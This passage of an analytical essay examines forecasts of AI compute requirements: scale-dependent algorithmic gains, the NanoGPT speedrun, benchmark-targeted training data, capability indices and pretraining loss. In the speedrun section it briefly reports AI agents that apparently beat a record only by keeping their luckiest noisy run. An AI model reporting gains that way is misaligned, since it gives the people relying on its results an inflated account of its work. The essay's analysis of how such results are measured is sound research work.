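| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes reduce the computing resources a model needs to relate each word to the words before it, and Sanderson and colleagues had classified both as compute-dependent. Both were harmful in the smaller model and nearly neutral in the larger one. This shift is in the predicted direction, but neither change became an improvement, and two sizes so close together are weak evidence about what happens at a scale a million times larger. The published losses are also inconsistent with the gains. In the larger model, both versions ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, so by the paper's definition their gains should have been at least 1.

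More surprisingly, the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that the gain was still above 1, but a forecaster needs it to stay constant as models grow.

Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain, which is also open to dispute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and one of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. If they are right, even more of past progress depended on scale than the 88% figure indicates.

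Some gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best alternatives to AdamW saved a modest amount of compute in small models, but the gain fell to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. Many of the larger speedups in earlier papers came from comparing a carefully tuned new optimiser with a badly tuned old one.

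A gain at small scale can become a loss at large scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens, or short pieces of text, from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. They trained models on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute to train a large model on the same text many times. Large models evidently learned something useful even from pages that the filters removed. In another test, they even benefited from additional documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

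The reversal depends on a shortage of good text. A developer with an unlimited supply of good new pages would have less reason to use bad ones. Mohri and colleagues predict that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, close to the whole of Common Crawl up to 2023, using no filter could become the best choice at about 10^30 FLOP, though they extrapolated this from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. That is below Cotra's central range for a transformative model, so filtering, which saves compute in today's training runs, could waste it in the run she forecasts.

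### Finding the methods that work at scale

Scale also affects which methods researchers discover. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the work with Sanderson, Josephson (2025) argues that laboratories need a lot of compute to recognise the most valuable innovations, because these can look useless or harmful in small tests. Josephson roughly estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

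Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though growing costs mean fewer runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which may be enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain. Both could be right about the past. If budgets for experiments stopped growing, Josephson would expect new methods to appear more slowly, while Davidson might not.

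### What this does to the forecast

A gain measured on a small benchmark may greatly understate the gain at the scale of a transformative model. If the gain grows as a power of compute, an exponent of only 0.05 would be hard to detect, because a hundred times as much compute would raise a gain of 1.5 only to 1.9. Over the 14 orders of magnitude between AlexNet and Cotra's central range, the same exponent would multiply the gain by five, while an exponent of −0.05 would divide it by five. No experiment has measured an exponent over a range nearly that wide.

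Cotra's starting compute requirement assumes the methods of 2020, so only savings relative to those methods lower it. Because they already included the transformer, the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs doesn't lower her requirement further, although it may well have raised the historical rates of efficiency gain that other forecasters now want to put into her model.

Whether the Chinchilla correction reduced the compute requirement depends on whether "the methods of 2020" include the older rule it replaced. If they do, the formula for the correction implies that a single paper from 2022 reduced the requirement about 35,000-fold at 10^31 FLOP. But Cotra's imaginary 2020 team has several years to prepare and would surely test the rule before using that much compute. It would probably find the mistake, in which case the starting estimate already included the correction and the requirement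 didn't fall.

Multiplying growth in compute by a yearly trend in efficiency creates a separate problem if budgets grow more slowly than their historical rate, as Cotra expected. Effective compute then depends on whether the efficiency gains came from new ideas or from using old ideas at larger scale, which makes no difference if budgets keep growing at that rate.

If scale contributed a factor of 1.76 to Ho and colleagues' rate of about 2.7-fold a year, as in the example above, then new methods contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5 (2.7/1.76).

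| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from scale | Yearly gain from new methods | Total efficiency gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 1.76 | 1.54 | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
| 1.87-fold | 1.28 | 1.54 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| None | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.5-fold | 19 months |

The middle row uses the growth in affordable compute that Cotra assumed after 2025. A forecaster who combined that growth with the full eight-month trend would overstate effective compute by a factor of about 23 after ten years. The last row may still be too optimistic, since it assumes researchers keep finding new methods just as quickly without larger experiments.

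Cotra's average rate of about 33% a year is slower than even the rate in the last row, so this objection does little to weaken her original forecast. It applies mainly to updates that insert a faster measured rate into her model and change nothing else. The size of the correction is uncertain because the exponent of 0.4 comes from small LSTMs and transformers, and the next important method may scale differently. Forethought points out that methods nobody can usefully test today might become worthwhile with larger budgets. In that case, progress at 10^31 FLOP could be faster than the historical record suggests, but only for developers who can afford to train at that scale.

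## Whether a gain on one task carries over to others

A method that saves the same proportion of compute at every scale may still save it only on the task researchers used to measure it. This was one of Cotra's reasons for assuming that compute requirements fall more slowly than benchmark gains suggest. She also cited researchers' direct work on raising benchmark scores and the possibility that a transformative model needs progress on several separate problems. Researchers have since produced evidence on all three points, most of it in 2025 and 2026.

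### A contest to reach one fixed score

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight H100 chips and a fixed collection of web text, and their model has to reach a pretraining loss of 3.28, about the same as the smallest version of GPT-2. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, counted 36 contributors and 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The training time fell 31-fold, from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

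That is about 6.5-fold a year, but most of it came from catching up with existing research. The record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed close to that until July, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The first 20 records mostly applied or adapted ideas from existing research. Of the total gain, METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3 to adapted ones and only 1.6 to ideas that contestants invented.

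*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) treats the contest's starting point as a 2019 method, so a gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years to 2026 works out to 1.61-fold a year. This is the fairer figure, since the imported ideas mostly date from those years. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer FLOP, and faster software contributed only about 1.1-fold during the contest.

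Direct optimisation was not enough to produce very fast progress here. The rate of 1.61-fold a year is slightly slower than the ImageNet rate and much slower than most estimates for frontier language models, including Ho's best guess of 10-fold in Epoch AI's survey. Contestants haven't run out of improvements, either. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors, whose answers imply that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, and the average gain per record has held steady.

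However, the contest's rules exclude much of what reduces the compute needed to train frontier models, including better text, larger scale and post-training. Gundlach estimates that better data, and better use of it, would raise the total gain from about 30-fold to 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year. The contest's slow rate is therefore weak evidence that general progress is faster than narrow progress, but better evidence that progress on a single metric can be slow even when many people work on it.

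It is more informative to compare the contest with other measurements of better methods that also leave out better data:

| Measurement | Period | Yearly gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, from Gundlach | 2019–2026 | 1.61-fold | 17 months |
| Published innovations, from Gundlach and colleagues | 2019–2023 | 1.30-fold | 32 months |
| Published model designs, from Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.24-fold | 39 months |

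The contest now looks fast, as Cotra would have expected. If over-optimisation explained all of the difference between the first two rows, methods in general would have improved at about 55% of the contest's rate. This reduction is somewhat larger than the one Cotra made for her medium-horizon network. Gundlach attributes part of the difference to over-optimisation and to tricks that won't work in larger models, but also suspects that the earlier study missed some innovations. The last row is harder to compare because it comes from benchmark scores rather than loss.

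Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale. For example, a learning rate that suits the contest's model may be wrong for a model of any other size. Still, Gundlach found that the contest's methods saved only slightly less compute in a model with 1.5 billion parameters than in one with 124 million.

Optimizing a single number can also produce gains that aren't real. METR had AI agents try to beat a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to succeed, but when METR timed their final versions again, it found no improvement over the starting point. The agents had kept the luckiest of many noisy runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make real improvements.

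Some of the contest's ideas have proved useful elsewhere. The Muon optimiser came from the third record, and developers have since used it to train much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the contest started from, also built nanochat, the small model that matches GPT-2 for a 600th of the cost. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says that many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the contest. Nanochat's score combines 22 tests, so methods developed to lower one loss also helped on a much broader measure. It is unclear how much of the 600-fold saving came from the contest, since cheaper hardware and better data also contributed.

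### Data chosen for the test

Developers can also improve a benchmark score by training on text that resembles the benchmark. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from training on such text. Qwen3, a 2025 model family, has practically the same design as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to Qwen3's training on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages.

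Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child whose whole upbringing prepares them for an exam will do better on it than an equally able child who has never seen one, but the second child may be better at things the exam doesn't test. Likewise, Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. A study that relies on benchmarks therefore measures what the newer data added but not what it displaced.

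Millidge based this judgement on experience in the field and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han's retraining experiment was a version of that test. They found a larger gain from data than from design, which supports Millidge, at least for small models and fairly easy tests.

One of their less expected results shows how much the choice of test matters. The Pile is a collection of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, models trained on the Pile did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, an older and far smaller collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and Patel and Han suggest that much of the Pile's specialised material didn't help models answer them.

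Gundlach raises a similar doubt about one of the best-known examples of progress from better training data. Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The copy was trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, whereas the original was probably trained on about 100 billion. Gundlach guesses that better text alone accounts for only a 2- to 4-fold gain, not the full tenfold difference. The copy was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value, which may be closer to HellaSwag than GPT-2's training text was. GPT-2's training also wasted compute by repeating the same text many times.

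Ho argues in Epoch AI's survey that models tuned to benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because models do generalise to some extent. Ho calls Millidge's argument the best case that better data explains most of the progress, but isn't convinced that the numbers support it, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found extremely fast rates. Tuning to benchmarks is less of a problem for the 2024 study of language models, because it measured loss on general text. But, as Ho told MIT CSAIL, that study doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

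### When a gain on one test lowers another

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a 2025 paper from Apple, measured what happens when developers aim for a benchmark on purpose. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a program that ranks web pages by their similarity to a benchmark's practice questions and keeps the top 10% of the text. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens chosen in this way. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

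| Test that the text resembles | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The model trained for HellaSwag scored barely above 25% on MMLU, which is about what a model would get by guessing, since each question has four possible answers. Its average over the ten tests was also lower than the 56.0 from training on unfiltered text, as were the averages of four of the other nine models trained for a single target.

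When a model trains on a fixed amount of text, adding a page about everyday situations means removing a page about something else, such as chemistry. If the added pages teach what the test covers, the model reaches the target score with less compute. Its other abilities may stay the same or get worse, depending on what the removed pages would have taught.

Even when the researchers targeted all ten tests together, the gain was uneven. Compared with training on unfiltered text, it was equivalent to using 10.4 times as much compute on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, 5.2 times as much on MMLU, and 1.8 times as much on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. If developers had taken two years to make this one improvement, the estimated halving time for compute requirements would be about 7 months based on ARC-Easy and 28 months based on Winogrande.

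Looking up information also helps more on some tests than on others. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), models retrieved passages from their pretraining data while answering questions, and this helped on all three tests. On MMLU, the gain was equivalent to using 4.86 times the compute on average, falling to 2.88 times for the largest model. The paper also reports that common open training collections contain 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500, a set of mathematics problems. A model that has seen a question before may need less compute to answer it without being any better at new ones.

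Leaked questions don't explain the Apple results, however. The researchers used only practice questions as targets, and removing text that overlapped with the real tests lowered the average score by just 0.2 points. The models had improved at the kinds of tasks in the tests, but not at everything else. With ten times as much training text, the model aimed at the ten tests beat its rivals on them but scored 44.2 on 39 other tests, compared with 46.3 for a model whose training text was chosen with an ordinary quality filter.

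When the researchers aimed at those 39 tests instead, the model scored 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above the ordinary filter's 64.8. Aiming at up to five of the 39 did not steadily improve the average on the original ten, but that average rose reliably as the researchers added more. A company that improves its data for a hundred kinds of work may therefore produce gains that carry over well, even if it aims every decision at a test.

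### Methods carry over better than data

Better methods seem less likely than better data to help on some tests and hurt on others. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's loss on general text relates to its loss on particular tests, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). Changing the training text shifted this relationship substantially, while model design had little effect and model size and optimiser settings had almost none.

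The table shows six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba belongs to a different family of designs. C4 is another collection of web pages. A lower loss is better.

| Training text | Design | Loss on HellaSwag | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.01 | 2.14 |
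| C4 | Llama | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.23 | 4.51 |

The two designs score similarly on both tests when trained on the same text. The ranking of the training texts depends on the test, with C4 giving the best results on HellaSwag and the worst on MMLU. The table also shows no sign that FineWeb-Edu is especially suited to HellaSwag. This weakens Gundlach's suspicion a little, although the table compares FineWeb-Edu with C4 and not with GPT-2's training text.

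If this pattern held exactly, gains from better methods would transfer perfectly. Let L be a model's loss on general text, and suppose its loss on any test is g(L), where g depends on the test and the training text but not on the method. If a new method reaches L with a fifth of the compute an old method needs, it also reaches g(L) with a fifth of the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5 on every test. Better training text changes g, and can change it differently for each test.

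The evidence for this is limited to ordinary language-model training and tests on short passages. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried passages of up to 3,076 tokens, so they would have missed a method that helps only with very long documents. They also cite another study in which one unusual training technique, starting with a shallow network and gradually adding layers, changed the relationship between loss and test scores.

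AlexNet and EfficientNet learned from the same images, so better data contributed nothing to the 44-fold fall in compute on ImageNet. The concern that training data was chosen to suit the test therefore hardly applies to the rate Cotra started from, although developers may have fitted their designs to ImageNet in other ways. It applies much more to newer estimates of faster progress, which rely on language models' benchmark scores.

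On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of Patel and Han's gain came from data and one-third from model designs. If gains from model designs carry over fully and gains from data don't carry over at all, a forecaster using this split should keep only a third of the measured rate. If half of the data gain carries over, that rises to two-thirds. Nobody has measured how much of the data gain would carry over to a transformative model, and the results with 39 tests suggest that it depends on how broadly developers choose their data.

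### Several problems that improve at different rates

Even if every measured gain is real, it may apply to only part of a larger system. Suppose a system has two separately trained components that each take half of the compute. The requirement for one halves every year, and for the other every four years. After t years, the total as a fraction of its starting value is

½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/4)

After eight years, the fast component needs 1/512 of the original total and the slow one needs 1/8. Together they need about 0.127 of that total, so the total has fallen about 8-fold. If both had halved every year, it would have fallen 256-fold.

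| Years | Fall in total compute | Slow component's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1-fold | 50% |
| 2 | 2.1-fold | 74% |
| 4 | 3.6-fold | 89% |
| 8 | 7.9-fold | 98% |
| 12 | 16-fold | 99.8% |

Progress slows even though neither component's rate changes. In the first two years, total compute halves about every 23 months. By the end, it halves about every four years, because almost all of the remaining compute goes to the slow component. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first two years would expect an 83-fold fall after 12 years, but the actual fall is 16-fold. After year eight, even a method that eliminated the fast component's compute use would reduce the total by less than 2%.

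This calculation holds only if the system needs both components, each has its own training run, and methods for one don't help the other. A robot could meet these conditions if its developers trained one network to understand instructions and another to control its limbs, using unrelated techniques. These were reasonable assumptions in 2020, when separate systems translated text, played games and recognised images.

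### General methods and general models

The transformer is the best-known example of a method that carried over. Its inventors presented it in 2017 as a system for translation, where it did well on a benchmark, and developers have since used it for general language models, images, speech and much else. It carried over even though Cotra's concern that researchers could make progress only through narrow proxies would have applied to a translation benchmark in 2017.

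The size of the transformer's saving differed between translation and language modeling. Hernandez and Brown estimated a 61-fold saving over an earlier translation system, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold saving over LSTMs for language models at 2023 scale. These comparisons use different older systems and different amounts of compute, so the gap between them is only weak evidence about how well the gain transferred. Still, the later figure couldn't have been worked out from the translation result alone. There is also a selection effect, since people remember the transformer because it spread to other tasks, and many methods that helped on one task didn't spread.

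A single training run now also serves many tasks. The same language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions, so adding up a separate compute requirement for each task would count the same training several times. If one run can teach every ability that the target needs, the requirement is closer to the largest of the separate requirements:

R(t) = max(R₁(t), R₂(t), …)

A general model needs a certain amount of compute to reach each ability, and the ability whose requirement falls most slowly can limit how fast the overall requirement falls. If two abilities start with the same requirement, and one requirement halves every year and the other every four years, the requirement for a model with both abilities falls only 4-fold in eight years. Such a large difference in rates is less likely when the abilities share a model, because a method that lowers the model's loss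 helps with both. It is more likely when progress comes from data that developers collect for one ability at a time.

Post-training again requires some separate compute for each kind of work. Millidge describes developers building practice environments for particular kinds of work, such as close copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites, and paying doctors and other experts to write questions and sample answers. If every occupation needs its own environments, and practice in one helps little with the others, the compute for this stage adds up as it does in the two-component example. The need for so much task-by-task work was one reason Millidge expected artificial general intelligence slightly later.

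When a developer pays experts for examples that let a model learn with fewer FLOP, it saves compute, but part of the cost moves to the experts' work, which the biological anchors model doesn't count. This makes a falling compute requirement a less complete measure of falling cost. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had yearly revenue of around a billion dollars in 2025.

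## Replacing the single benchmark with a broader measure

If a gain on one test carries over unevenly to others, forecasters can try to measure many abilities at once. They can combine scores from many benchmarks into an index, or use pretraining loss to track how well models predict text in general. Other forecasters extrapolate a trend in what models can do instead of estimating the compute requirement.

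### Many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks wear out. Within a few years the best models answer nearly everything correctly, and researchers write a harder test on which older models score close to zero. No single test separates both the models of 2022 and those of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It models the score of each AI system on each benchmark as

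score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce the published scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is C, rescaled for convenience.

Suppose s is 1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 0 and 3. An old model with a capability of 0 scores 50% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one. A new model with a capability of 5 scores 99% and 88%. Neither benchmark compares the old and new models well. A third model, with a capability of 2, scores 88% and 27%. Its results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts all three models on the same scale.

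Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI can choose the units. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve by 16.6 points a year, a figure Ivanov (2026) uses for comparison in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

To turn index points into a compute requirement, a forecaster compares the gain from a year of better methods with the gain from extra compute, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for ImageNet accuracy. Combining benchmarks doesn't make the answer less sensitive to the gain from extra compute. Suppose a year of better methods adds 12 points. The requirement then falls 6.3-fold a year if a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, and 16-fold if it adds 10.

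*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, by its main method, that the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls about sixfold a year, halving every 4.6 months. This is well inside the 2-fold to 50-fold interval that Ho gave a few months later in Epoch AI's survey.

The index does help with transfer, because a trick that works on only one benchmark raises it very little. It helps much less with the target, because nobody has worked out what ECI score a transformative model would need. If scores rise 16.6 points a year from GPT-5's in August 2025, a forecaster who guesses 200 would expect a transformative model in August 2028, and one who guesses 250 would expect it in August 2031.

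Equal differences in ECI scores may not be equal differences in capability. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The formula above determines how far apart two models score. A different formula could keep every model in the same order but stretch one part of the scale, which could turn a straight line on the index into a curve.

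### How broad the index is

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the ECI with three other measures: METR's time horizon (the length of software task that a model can complete), an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. For the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

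WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers haven't targeted much in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. But the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

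Agreement between the measures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If developers train heavily on checkable problems and most benchmarks consist of them, every index will bend upwards together. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, advises against taking even clever composite indices too seriously, because developers have strong reasons to raise them.

The trend also depends on which company is leading. According to a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, the frontier's 2024 acceleration was an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If each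 company sped up once for the same reason, forecasters have less reason to expect a third acceleration than if the whole field had accelerated twice.

### Pretraining loss as a general measure

Loss has an advantage over any collection of tests because nobody has to decide which questions matter. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". From the first three words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it assigns "chocolate" a probability of 40%, the loss for that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The average loss per word over a large text is the log-perplexity.

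In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that perplexity is the quantity to watch. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that training a model to predict a very large body of text produces its intelligence, and that most other techniques only make use of it. To support the proposal, OpenAI published its base models' log-perplexity on text from its own codebase that the models had not trained on.

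According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These increases look small compared with the change in what the models could do.

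Nearly all of the recent improvement came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, where Cotra now works. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The data cover 13 models, and the fit leaves out an unreleased one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for this ratio as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

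### What the faster fall implies for compute

Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown, since each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Suppose a loss of 0.5 is unavoidable and the rest scales as compute to the power −0.15. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 then takes about 7 times as much compute, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 15 times as much.

The same kind of law gives a rough idea of what the break implies. At a given loss, a curve that falls k times as fast needs the logarithm of effective compute to grow k times as fast. If effective compute was growing g-fold a year before the break, it has to grow g^k-fold a year just after it:

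| Yearly growth before the break | If loss falls 4 times as fast | 7.1 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 18-fold | 58-fold |
| 2-fold | 16-fold | 137-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 3-fold | 81-fold | 2,400-fold | 59,000-fold |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the unavoidable part of the loss or the exponent, but both cancel out of this comparison. The results still depend on the growth before the break, and they range from unremarkable to absurdly high. The higher ones suggest that a simple scaling law with steady growth is the wrong description of what happened.

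Effective compute also includes larger training runs, so even a reliable figure would not be a rate of algorithmic progress. To separate algorithmic progress from larger training runs, a forecaster would need to know how many FLOP were used to train each model, but the chart's horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on that axis.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. *AI in 2025* puts GPT-4.5, from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^26. Anthropic's newer models were thus more capable than GPT-4.5 with less than a quarter of its training compute, which is hard to explain without better methods or data. However,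 the comparison gives only a lower limit on the efficiency gain, and GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model to compare against.

### A backlog or a new pace

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI's break has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems with large training runs, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and then used a stock of unused computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough for that, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

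gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that it is the explanation to beat. If it is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91. If the model at 0.76 dates from around September 2026, as gw's timeline suggests, loss fell by about 0.043 a year in between. That is twice the slow rate and little more than a quarter of the fast one.

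The forecast depends heavily on which rate is used. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though it uses "transformative" more loosely than Cotra does. Log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the fast rate, about a year and a half to two years at the average rate, and about three to four years at the slow rate.

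Anthropic's loss curve gives the backlog explanation some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A company with no backlog should show a smaller speedup, as Anthropic does. But its loss still seems to have fallen faster than before, so a delay at OpenAI may not be the whole explanation. AI systems now do part of the research at both companies, which could be speeding up pretraining progress, but neither loss curve can be used to distinguish this effect from better work by people.

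Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into units, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss per token of 0.947 instead of 0.90. That increase would hide about two years of progress at the slow rate. The tokenizer changed well before 2026, so this can't have produced the recent fall, but it could make the earlier years look too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high.

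The philosopher Toby Ord also suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and that recent models might look better on code because developers train them on more of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ivanov independently calculated the perplexity of open-weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text written after the models' training data ended, and the three results rose and fell together. This makes Ord's objection about code less likely to be right, at least if OpenAI's models behave like open-weight ones.

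### Similar loss, different capability

Loss describes a model before post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki and named this as a drawback. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, with capability scores from an index of the same kind as the ECI:

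| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the ECI score rose by 22 points while loss barely moved. That is about 16 months of frontier progress at the ECI's usual pace. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal loss and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

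Kaplan also objected that developers could change the loss without changing the model much, for instance through the mix of training text or the format of the evaluation. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. Kaplan's remaining worry, that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, is about regulation and doesn't affect whether loss is a good measure.

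To estimate how much progress doesn't show up in loss, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. When two models had the same perplexity but were released a year apart, the later one scored 6.9 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss.

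That half is probably an underestimate for the years since 2022. Every model in the sample was already a reasoning model, so the sample doesn't include a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov also says the result may not carry over to closed models. Still, a forecaster who estimates compute requirements from loss alone seems likely to miss much of what makes each FLOP more useful.

### Why the index stayed straight when loss did not

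If loss reflects general ability, the ECI should also have bent upwards in early 2026, but it didn't. Neither did the METR Capability Index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The post's full title adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

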